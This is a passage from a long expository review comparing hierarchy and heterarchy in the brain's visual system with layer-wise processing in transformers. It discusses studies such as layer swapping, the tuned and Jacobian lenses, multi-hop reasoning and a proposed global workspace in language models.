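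One objection is that recordings from early areas may be too noisy or too coarse to drive an early layer, which needs fine detail. Errors introduced there may also grow as they pass through the network. Sexton and Love reply that data too poor to drive a layer can't support a claim of correspondence with it either. They also added noise to the network and found that later layers reduced its effect. When they replaced the brain data with compressed versions of the images, the earliest layers worked best, so the method doesn't automatically favour late ones.

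These replies address bias in the method better than they address the quality of the recordings. Each compressed image had 1,200 numbers and no measurement noise. Sexton and Love say that early layers do better only when there are enough data. A scan of V1 may lose the detail that an early layer needs but keep enough to suggest a category.

As with probes, the information may also be readable from V1 without the brain using it. Photographs of ships tend to contain a lot of blue, so a translation fitted to V1 activity could learn to predict "ship" from colour. The experiment shows that matching by correlation does not establish a shared function, but leaves open what V1 contributes to recognition.

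### Which area leads?

Higher areas could also send category information back to lower ones. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* notes that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream runs alongside at least one connection of another kind. Sexton and Love therefore used the monkey recordings to test the timing in 10-millisecond steps. Their method, Granger causality, measures whether one area's past activity improves a prediction of another area's activity that already uses the second area's own past.

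V4 at first led IT in overall neural firing, as a hierarchy would predict. But IT led V4 in category information, measured by how well each area could drive the network's answer. Later in the response, each area's past activity helped predict the other's on both measures. If these results reflect real influence, which area leads depends on the kind of signal and on how long ago the image appeared. The two areas would then have no single ranking, making them a heterarchy in the strict sense.

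But Granger causality measures whether one signal helps predict another, so a third area that sent the same information to IT first and to V4 slightly later could produce the same result. The timing data also cover only V4 and IT, so the idea that feedback brings category information to V1 is an extrapolation.

Evidence from difficult images also points to recurrence. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found hundreds of images that primates recognised better than feedforward networks did. The activity in IT that identified the object appeared about 30 milliseconds later for these images than for images on which primates and networks did equally well. Feedforward networks predicted about half of the variation in IT's earliest response to images, but less than 20% of the variation 150 to 200 milliseconds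 after the image appeared, when IT activity began to identify the object in many of the difficult images.

Kar and colleagues concluded that recurrence is critical for recognising objects quickly. But very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent networks both predicted the late responses better than ordinary feedforward networks did. Kar and colleagues suggest that extra processing steps and recurrence can be functionally equivalent, as one would expect, since a loop can be unrolled into a sequence of feedforward steps. The late responses are good evidence that IT needs more processing for some images. The argument that loops provide this processing also depends on anatomy, since the ventral stream has many return connections and no long stack of extra areas.

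A 2025 human study, *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, combined brain scans with scalp recordings of electrical activity. Recurrent activity changed responses in the early visual cortex and then in a higher object-processing area, where it shifted the response from features of medium complexity to more complex ones. This order would fit a signal that returns to an early area and then travels up again.

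### Signals across the whole brain

The studies described so far examined a few visual areas. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of laboratories in Europe and the United States, recorded from much of the mouse brain during a single task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 279 brain areas.

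The analysis covered 201 regions with enough clearly separated neurons. Activity in 163 of them could predict how fast the mouse was turning the wheel. Activity in nearly every region also differed between rewards and errors, although part of that difference may come from the mouse licking up the reward.

Signals about the pattern on the screen were more restricted. With the other variables held constant, about 0.5% of neurons responded to which side the pattern appeared on, compared with 4% for the mouse's upcoming choice. An analysis that pooled neurons from all the mice was more sensitive and found a difference between left and right patterns in 104 regions. How widespread a signal appears therefore depends partly on how many neurons an analysis combines.

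In the same recordings, the visual signal moved through the first few areas in a clear sequence and then reached many others. The difference between left and right patterns appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes, after 42 in V1, and after 57 and 78 in two other visual areas. Several regions in the midbrain and hindbrain followed at 100 to 120 milliseconds.

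Signals related to movement appear nearly everywhere in the brain, but they are stronger in some areas than in others. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, predicted neural activity in mice from video of their faces and paws. The video explained about 18% of the variation in activity in the medulla, which controls movements of the mouth and face, and about 10% in the midbrain. Activity in the medulla also tended to match movements that were about to happen, as expected of an area that helps to produce them.

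Movement affects so much of the brain that its effects can easily be mistaken for responses to something else. Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, trained mice to keep still while they watched a moving pattern and to lick when it sped up. The pattern's speed also fluctuated slightly throughout, so the researchers could look for responses to visual evidence while the mice weren't moving. They found such responses in most of the areas they recorded, including parts of the frontal cortex and the cerebellum. Visual areas responded first and briefly. Many later areas held the signal for several hundred milliseconds and accumulated evidence in parallel.

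A second paper from the International Brain Laboratory is about expectation. In the wheel task, the pattern appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a while, and then the favoured side changed without warning. Mice learned to use this bias, choosing the rewarded side 58.7% of the time even when no pattern was visible. If expectation entered only when the brain makes a decision, it should be absent from the early visual areas.

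In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) looked for the expectation in activity recorded before each pattern appeared. They could read it in 73 of 242 regions, including V1 and the visual part of the thalamus as well as areas involved in decisions and movement. This count uses a lenient threshold that about 12 regions would pass by chance. When they combined the recordings with brain imaging and applied a stricter threshold, 58 regions remained.

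A mouse that expects the pattern on the left might also lean or look to the left, so these signals could reflect posture. To check, Findling and colleagues estimated how much of the expectation they could predict from video of the mouse, subtracted that part, and tried to read the remainder from neural activity. They largely succeeded, and a similar check with eye position gave the same result for V1 and the visual thalamus. The movements captured on video don't explain the signal, though the video may have missed others.

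They also applied Granger causality to the expectation signal and found influence in both directions between early and higher areas. Loops of three areas, each predicting the next, were more common than expected by chance, and the areas in such a loop can't be ranked in a hierarchy. This result has the same weakness as the one for V4 and IT.

These maps don't show how many of the regions the task requires, because, as with Haxby's scans, a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use. Findling and colleagues found that the expectation they read from neural activity predicted the mice's choices when no pattern was visible, which makes it more likely that the brain uses that signal. But Meshulam and colleagues point out that silencing some regions with decision-related activity has had little effect on behaviour.

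### The evidence for order

The best evidence for a functional hierarchy comes from recordings within the visual system. In 2019 Julie Harris and colleagues traced connections in the mouse brain and ranked brain areas by the layers where these connections end. Siegle, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Survey of spiking in the mouse visual system reveals functional hierarchy*, then compared a ranking of this kind with the activity of tens of thousands of units in six cortical and two thalamic areas.

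Siegle and colleagues found that the relative timing of activity in different areas followed the anatomical order. Areas higher in the order responded later, their responses lasted longer, and their neurons responded to larger parts of the visual field. During a visual task, activity in higher areas was more closely related to the animal's choice. Because the order came from anatomy, the recordings could easily have contradicted it. Their agreement is strong evidence that the anatomical order is related to function, at least in mice.

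A newer study supports the order without recordings of neural activity. *The Logic of Thalamic Inputs onto the Molecular Taxonomy of Cortical Neurons* (Ge, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified the types of cortical neuron that receive signals from different parts of the mouse thalamus. Inputs that carry signals up reached different mixtures of cell types from those that carry signals down. These mixtures revealed a hierarchy of visual areas, and the areas' similarity in cells and molecules independently predicted the same hierarchy.

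Some other supporting papers are not fully independent evidence, because they all use recordings from the Allen Institute, the source of Siegle and colleagues' data. *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies* began with rats and used the Allen recordings to check its results in mice. *Bracket Coding*, from 2026, relies mainly on these recordings. It describes activity that stays fairly stable for short intervals and then changes abruptly, a pattern that appears first in the thalamus and becomes stronger along the hierarchy. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* takes the order of areas as a first approximation and doesn't test it.

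The anatomical evidence is also mixed. *Hierarchical and nonhierarchical features of the mouse visual cortical network* examined connections from ten visual areas and found forward and backward relationships between connected pairs, but the hierarchical levels overlapped and several circuits had no hierarchical arrangement. The ventral stream was more strictly hierarchical than the dorsal stream, which deals more with space and movement.

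Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what researchers measured. Studies of the first response to an image tend to find an ordered sequence, while studies of choice, expectation and movement find signals in many areas at once, often with influence in both directions. The same brain can show both patterns, and the timing results for V4 and IT suggest that it does so within a fraction of a second. The evidence supports an ordered first sweep through the visual system much better than it supports a fixed order for everything that follows.

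### Proposals for a flatter cortex

Some neuroscientists want to replace the standard picture instead of adding feedback to it. Mototaka Suzuki, Cyriel Pennartz and Jaan Aru proposed the "shallow brain hypothesis" in 2023. They start from the anatomical finding that cortical areas at every level exchange signals directly with structures beneath the cortex. In their view, the cortical hierarchy works together with many shorter, parallel routes, so a signal can affect behaviour without passing through every level.

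Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) go further in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, also starting from established anatomy. V2 receives input from the thalamus as well as from V1, so the two areas can work in parallel. The primary areas for vision, hearing and touch connect directly with one another in both directions, which makes them hard to rank. As far as anyone knows, every cortical column (a small vertical group of neurons) sends output to parts of the brain that control movement.

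Their explanation of these facts is an untested theory. Each column, even in V1, would learn models of complete objects by combining sensory input with information about how the eye or finger is moving. The connections between levels would link parts to wholes. When someone looks at a cup with a logo on it, for example, a lower area would represent the logo and a higher area the cup. A moment later, the higher area might represent the logo and the lower area one of its letters. An area's rank in the wiring would therefore stay fixed, but it could represent large or small objects.

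Sexton and Love's result for V1 places information about whole objects in an early area, as this theory predicts. But they think the information comes back from higher areas, whereas Hawkins and colleagues expect an early area to recognise objects on its own. The finding that category information appeared in IT before V4 fits feedback better. A clearer test would be to silence the higher areas and then look for category information in V1.

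### What carries over to artificial networks

The brain's wiring is a poor guide to a language model's. The cortex has feedback connections, while an ordinary transformer has none within a forward pass. Feedback in the cortex is therefore no evidence of loops in a transformer, nor is the ordered spread of activity through the visual system evidence that a transformer's layers form stages.

Skip connections carry information past some layers, much as the residual stream does. Nonaka and colleagues found that in networks with these connections, the brain area that best matched each layer moved back and forth between V1 and V3 instead of rising steadily with depth. They suggest that skip connections carry simple features into later layers, where the features mix with more complex ones. This is another reason for caution, although the study covered only image networks and transformers may behave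 differently.

The problems of inference apply more directly to language models. A researcher comparing two models could repeat Sexton and Love's test by translating activity from a layer of one model and inserting it into the other. If the second model still gives the right answer, the translated activity contains enough information for the remaining layers to produce it. This doesn't show that the two layers do the same job, because the translation may have learned a shortcut.

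Similarly, a researcher who ranks attention heads by their influence on one another should count how many other rankings fit equally well. If hundreds of thousands do, only the relationships that all of them share are findings about the model. Researchers who find a widespread signal should also control for confounds, as Findling and colleagues did for posture. The probes of written reasoning needed a similar control for position.

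Averages also need careful interpretation. Sexton and Love's main analysis of the monkey data combined activity over 100 milliseconds. This showed that both V4 and IT carried category information, but only the analysis in 10-millisecond steps could show that IT had it first. Similarly, an average over many prompts could show that two components of a language model both matter but hide that their roles change from one prompt to the next.

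## Do a language model's layers carry out an ordered series of steps?

A transformer's layers always run in the same order, which appears similar to the ordered first sweep of activity through the visual system. But a fixed order doesn't mean that each layer needs the result of the one before it. People signing a birthday card, for example, go one after another, though the order hardly matters.

A language model's layers could work in two ways. Each layer might build new features from those that earlier layers made, as in the pipeline account of BERT. Or many layers might make similar small corrections to a running vector that already holds a rough answer. A layer-by-layer explanation suits the first case, but in the second it would describe stages that the model doesn't have.

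### One update rule, two pictures

Let h(l) be the residual stream as it enters layer l, and f(h(l)) what that layer adds to it. Each layer has its own f. The stream then changes by the rule

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

This rule allows both pictures, so the architecture alone doesn't settle which is right. Suppose h is a single number and every layer adds half the remaining distance to 10. Starting from 0, three layers give 5, 7.5 and 8.75. Removing any one layer gives a final value of 7.5, and swapping two changes nothing. Suppose instead that one layer adds 3 and the next doubles the total. Starting from 1, they give 8, but in the opposite order they give 5.

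The rule also creates many routes through the network. With two layers, f and then g, the output is

h(2) = h(0) + f(h(0)) + g(h(0) + f(h(0)))

With two layers, f and g, a signal can bypass both, pass through only f, pass through only g, or pass through both. Each further layer doubles the number of routes, so n layers give 2ⁿ routes. Most routes pass through about half the layers, just as most long runs of coin tosses are about half heads.

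Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, used this expansion to explain a surprising result in image recognition. They deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks. No deletion made a noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that shrink the image. In VGG, an older design without bypasses, deleting any one of 15 layers reduced performance to chance. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about one route in a thousand, but the residual network's error rate was still only about 0.2. Shuffling blocks also raised the error gradually.

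Veit and colleagues concluded that the network behaves like a large group of shallower networks whose outputs add up. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, replied that this group consists mostly of routes shorter than half the network's depth at first, but gets deeper during training. Counting the routes also doesn't show how the network uses them. Because g is non-linear and receives h(0) + f(h(0)) as one input, its output can't generally be divided into a separate contribution from each route.

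### Reading a prediction halfway

If layers refine a running answer, it should be possible to read a rough version of that answer partway through. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, tries to do this by skipping the remaining layers. It takes the stream at layer l, rescales it as the model would at the end, and applies W, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token:

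scores at layer l = W · rescale(h(l))

The logit lens treats the later layers' contributions as zero and assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at layer 5 as at the end. These assumptions work reasonably well in GPT-2, where the predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the assumptions fail in some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had last read.

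The lens also systematically favoured some words. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of the 160-million-weight and 12-billion-weight versions of Pythia differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems with a learned translation for each layer:

scores at layer l = W · rescale(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

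The vector b(l) represents the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A(l) converts one layer's coordinates into those of the last. Training adjusts only A and b, to make the result match the model's own final prediction. This "tuned lens" predicted the final output much better than the logit lens did, and its predictions tended to approach that output smoothly from layer to layer. The A and b trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighbouring layers, so the coordinates seem to change gradually.

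The tuned lens's predictions move smoothly towards the model's final output from layer to layer. This fits the idea that layers repeatedly correct a prediction, but the method partly favours that result. The tuned lens is trained only to match the final output, so it is poorly suited to revealing an intermediate result that corresponds to a different word. A model could work in distinct steps even as its final answer became steadily easier to predict.

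### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Changing the order of the layers is a more direct test. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, without retraining them. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the models generally kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

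Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged whole stretches of middle layers. They tested Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on science questions, common sense, word prediction and school mathematics, again without retraining. The table lists the main changes they tested, from most to least harmful to the model's performance.

| Change to the middle layers | What it tests | Result |
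|---|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | Whether they do the same job | Falls quickly to chance |
| Skip them | Whether the model needs them | Gradual loss |
| Run them side by side and average their outputs | Whether they need one another's results | Gradual loss, except in mathematics |
| Run them in reverse | Whether the trained order matters | Gradual loss |
| Run them in random order | The same, with some of the order intact | Smaller loss |

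Reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, so they still contributed something useful out of order. If they formed a strict chain, reversing them should do at least as much harm as skipping them, because every layer would receive the wrong input. But the layers don't all do the same job, since replacing them with copies of one layer did more harm than skipping them. Sun and colleagues compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas along a line, one adding birds and another wheels. The painters share a style and can change places, but if the same wheel is painted ten times, later painters can't use the canvas.

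Running the middle layers in parallel and feeding their averaged output back through them three times worked better than a single parallel pass. This suggests that some layers contribute only after receiving other layers' output, which a second pass provides.

The exception for mathematics also suggests that layers depend on one another. On a problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, the model with parallel layers set up the right sums but calculated them incorrectly, giving 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust to changes in layer order.

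### Four stages, with blurred edges

Lad and colleagues explained the difference between the ends and the middle by proposing four "stages of inference":

- Detokenization, in the first layers, joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest here.
- Feature engineering, up to about halfway, builds up information about the context. Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token.
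- Prediction ensembling turns that information into candidate tokens. Neurons that promote particular tokens appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through.
- Residual sharpening, in the last layers, removes what is no longer needed. Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them.

They call the evidence tentative. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and several stages can run at once. The measurements average over many tokens, so a model may process an individual fact or name in a different way. Later researchers have also drawn the boundaries differently. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) uses three stages and finds that looped models often repeat them in each loop.

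The change near the midpoint has better support than the exact number of stages, because a different team found it in a much larger model with other measurements. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, mostly on mathematics problems. The size of what each layer added, relative to the stream it was added to, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Through much of the first half, what layers added also tended to point against the existing stream, which erases information, whereas after the midpoint it mostly strengthened what was already there.

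They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. These contributions changed a great deal when the skipped layer was in the first half but little when it was in the second, even though skipping a second-half layer affected the model's next-token prediction just as much. When they skipped a second-half layer only at earlier tokens, the model's processing of later tokens barely changed. The second-half layers therefore seem to adjust the current prediction largely independently, while the first-half layers build on one another more.

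### Do harder problems use more layers?

If layers carry out the steps of a problem in order, a problem with more steps should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score". Like the measure in the BERT studies, it is an average layer, but each layer is weighted by the effect of skipping it. The score didn't rise when questions combined more facts or when mathematics problems were harder. They also trained linear maps to predict activity in the 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model from activity in the 1.5-billion-weight one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers.

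This is good evidence that these models don't extend their processing to suit the problem, but weaker evidence that they never work in steps. The depth score counts effects on later tokens, so if a model completes its last step at the final token, where it produces the answer, that step will hardly affect the score. The score also uses only 20 examples per difficulty level. A linear map that works well shows that two layers hold similar information but, as with probes, doesn't show how each model computed it.

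A second test avoids the first problem. Csordás and colleagues erased one token's vector at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B to find out at which layer the output stopped depending on it. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle layers, and the later numbers did not matter for more layers than the earlier ones. If the model worked through the problem in order, the later numbers should have mattered for more layers. The result was less clear for a question that combined two facts.

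*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained for reasoning, underuse their depth, but it calls for better measures of effective depth.

The limit may also come from training rather than from the transformer architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics, and all the models used more depth for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers, and stronger still when the models were trained to predict only the answers and not the questions.

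### A few blocks, many times

If several layers make the same kind of correction, one block of weights, applied repeatedly, should be able to replace them. Sun and colleagues' copied layer failed, but that doesn't rule this out, because the layer hadn't been trained to run repeatedly. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained blocks to do so in vision transformers, which process patches of an image as a language model processes tokens.

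They first measured how similar each layer's activity was to every other layer's, and used this to divide the network into a few consecutive phases. They then trained one block per phase to run as many times as the phase had layers. The blocks had to reproduce the activity of every original layer, not just the final output. The table compares the results with the original network, DINOv2 ViT-B, and its smaller version, ViT-S.

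| Network | Correct image labels | Score for labelling image regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 |
| 3 repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 |
| 4 repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 |
| ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6 |
| ViT-B (the original) | 84.5% | 47.5 |

Two blocks kept 96% of the original network's accuracy at classifying images but lost more on the finer task of labelling regions within them, where even four blocks did worse than ViT-S. Accuracy held when layers were swapped within a phase but collapsed when they were swapped between phases. In this network, the order of the phases matters much more than the order of the layers within them.

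Each repeated block also received a signal for the layer it was imitating, so it could act differently on each round, unlike the simplest kind of loop. In a version with three blocks, adding this signal raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% before further training. Jacobs and colleagues also found that repeated blocks could imitate untrained vision transformers even better than trained ones. Some of the repetition must come from the architecture, so successfully compressing a network doesn't by itself show that training has produced a repeated procedure.

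Some newer vision models are built to run a single block at every step. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026), this lets researchers follow the same head or neuron through the whole computation. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) also uses one shared block, but changes the mixture of weights in its MLP from step to step because different depths still seem to need different processing. In such networks, "layer 7" refers to a step in the computation, not a separate part of the network. None of these vision results shows that an ordinary language model can be compressed in the same way.

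### When the first answer comes too late

Questions that combine two facts provide the best evidence that order matters. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each name appears. They excluded questions that a model could answer without the song or without the word "performer", since those might not need two steps.

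To read a vector, they inserted it into a second prompt that made the model describe what the vector represented. If the model began to describe John Lennon, they counted him as present in the vector. They looked for the bridge at the last token of "Imagine" and for the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the average layer where each first appeared. The failures are questions the model got wrong even though it gave both facts correctly when asked for each separately.

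| Model (layers) | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failures | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge appeared before the answer, as an ordered computation would require. Biran and colleagues suggest that failures occur when the bridge forms too late, after the layers that could have looked up the second fact. The averages only partly support this, since the bridge came later in failures in four of the six models, by just 0.2 layers in one, and slightly earlier in the other two.

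The main test, "back-patching", copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave it a second pass through some of its layers. This corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some corrections may come from the number of attempts. The method also doesn't yet include a way to choose the pair in advance.

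Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the explanation by training an 8-layer transformer on invented facts. The model saw every fact alone, but saw only some of them combined in two-step questions. It later learned to answer new combinations if the second fact was one of those used in the two-step questions, but accuracy stayed near chance if the second fact had only appeared alone.

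The reason seems to be which layers learned each fact. When the model answered a question about a single fact, the lower layers had found the answer by layer 5, and a linear map could reproduce almost everything the upper layers then did. The upper layers had learned to pass answers on rather than look them up, but a two-step question relies on them for the second lookup. When Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that both steps used the same weights, the model succeeded on all the types of combination. This supports the late-step explanation more strongly than back-patching does, though it comes from a very small model in an artificial setting.

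The order can reverse on longer questions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used a similar reading method on questions with up to four steps. They found the usual order on two-step questions. On four-step questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once, and that later attention layers pick out the relevant one.

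A readable answer may be only a guess from the wording of the question. When Liu and colleagues disrupted early activity in Llama 3 8B, the tokens at the end of the question, where the early answer appeared, mattered much less than the subject's token. In the weaker GPT-J, the end of the question mattered more. The early answer may therefore contribute to a weak model's guesses without replacing the ordered steps in a stronger one. Their result still shows that the order in which names become readable cannot be treated as the order in which the model derives them.

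### What a layer number is worth

The experiments on order conflict less than they seem. Swapping two neighbours in a 32-layer model reverses the order of only one of its 496 pairs of layers. If layer 20 depends on layer 9's output, swapping layers 14 and 15 leaves that dependence intact. Csordás and colleagues found that layers that build directly on each other's output are often far apart. A model can therefore keep working after most swaps and still depend on order for particular computations, especially in arithmetic and questions with several steps. Results averaged over ordinary text will mostly hide this dependence.

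The value of a layer-by-layer explanation also depends on where the layers are. At the very start, position matters a lot, and the claim that the first layer prepares the input for the rest is easy to test. In the middle, saying that "layer 17 handles syntax" adds little if layer 16 or 18 could run in its place with nearly the same result. It is safer there to describe a range of layers or a dependence between two particular components. In much of the second half, layers mostly adjust the same prediction independently, so a sum of their separate contributions is a better description than a chain of steps. In some models, position matters again for the last layer or two.

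Researchers can test the ordered steps in a circuit diagram in the same way. If the diagram shows a head in layer 9 passing a name to an MLP in layer 12, running layer 12 before layer 9 should disrupt that behaviour much more than swapping two layers that the diagram doesn't connect. If both changes disrupt it equally, the arrow may still correctly describe one run, but the experiment gives no reason to think that this order matters.

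## Do language models have a shared internal workspace?

To answer a two-step question, a model has to make the result of the first step available to whatever carries out the second. It could have a separate route for each kind of result, or put many kinds of result into one format that many components can use. Global workspace theory describes the second arrangement in the brain.

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988. Specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, work in parallel and largely on their own. They compete to place information in a shared workspace, which holds very little at a time and broadcasts its contents to all of them. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applies this to people who fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit while counting one team's passes. The counting task occupies the workspace, so information about the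 gorilla may never enter it.

In a later version of the theory, called the global neuronal workspace, neurons with long-range connections form the workspace, and recurrent loops amplify and sustain whatever enters it. Entry is sudden and all-or-none, and neuroscientists call it ignition. The theory is disputed even for brains. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) notes that the largest test against rival theories, with 256 participants, challenged two of the theory's predictions.

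This organisation combines features of hierarchy and heterarchy. The specialised processes have no fixed ranking, because vision may supply the shared content at one moment and memory at the next, and each receives what the others supply. But everything they share passes through one hub, the workspace, which therefore ranks highest in the topological sense that Burnston and Haueis describe, whatever it contains.

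Every layer of a transformer reads the residual stream and adds to it, and *The Ignition Index* (2026) compares this arrangement to a workspace. But a workspace has to be selective, and later layers can read everything in the stream, including information that only one of them uses. A transformer therefore has a workspace only if some contents of the stream are available for many purposes while the rest serve narrow ones.

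### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic presented evidence that language models have a shared internal workspace. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and looked for activity that makes a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

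Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with small changes. Suppose that raising one number in the stream at layer 20 by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer's stream by 0.02. The ratio, 2, is a derivative. A Jacobian is a table of these ratios for every pair of numbers in the two vectors. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the table at each layer for 1,000 prompts and averaged the results:

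J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. To read a layer, they use J(ℓ) in place of all the layers that follow and then apply the model's usual output step:

scores at layer ℓ = W · rescale(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ))

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activity tends to make the model output. Leaving out J(ℓ) gives the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens isn't trained to match the final output, so it is better at revealing intermediate results. On a question that required first identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed the answer, "red", from early on, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

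The rows of W · J(ℓ) give one direction in the stream for each token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small push in this direction raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could reproduce any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the "J-space" as the activity that a few of them, usually no more than 25, can produce with no negative weights. These directions use the same numbers in the stream as everything else, so the J-space is not a separate compartment.

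The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream's activity. Its contents looked like a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that band the readouts were mostly noise, and after it they mainly showed the next token. Within the band, about 25 directions were typically active at once, though many corresponded to aspects of the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any time across the band, and one or two at any single layer.

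### Swapping Spanish for French

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by exchanging two of them. If the stream contains 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.5 of "French", the swap makes it 0.5 of "Spanish" and 3 of "French" and leaves everything else unchanged. They gave the model a Spanish passage, without naming the language, and made the swap while it read each of several questions:

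| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the stated answers on almost every trial but had little effect on the last two tasks. The word "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every condition. As with probes, a word could appear in a readout without the model using it.

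A swap can also change an intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed to match the replacement 70% of the time.

Other directions might work equally well, so these swaps don't show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, and divided each into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28% of trials, and on 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space activity at its normal values.

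They tested whether different processes can read the same content by replacing "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to match. But over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, this kind of swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present, as number words were. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them don't match the ones the lens finds.

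*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a stricter version of this test for models with a built-in workspace. For example, one part of a model might send "France" to another part that must name the capital. Researchers then replace that message with one from a question about Japan's currency. The answer will be "Paris" if the receiver ignores the message, "yen" if it passes on an answer worked out elsewhere, and "Tokyo" if it combines the message with its own knowledge. The paper found all three behaviours among trained models with such workspaces. The China swap resembles the third, since one change produced a different suitable answer to each question.

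### Removing the J-space

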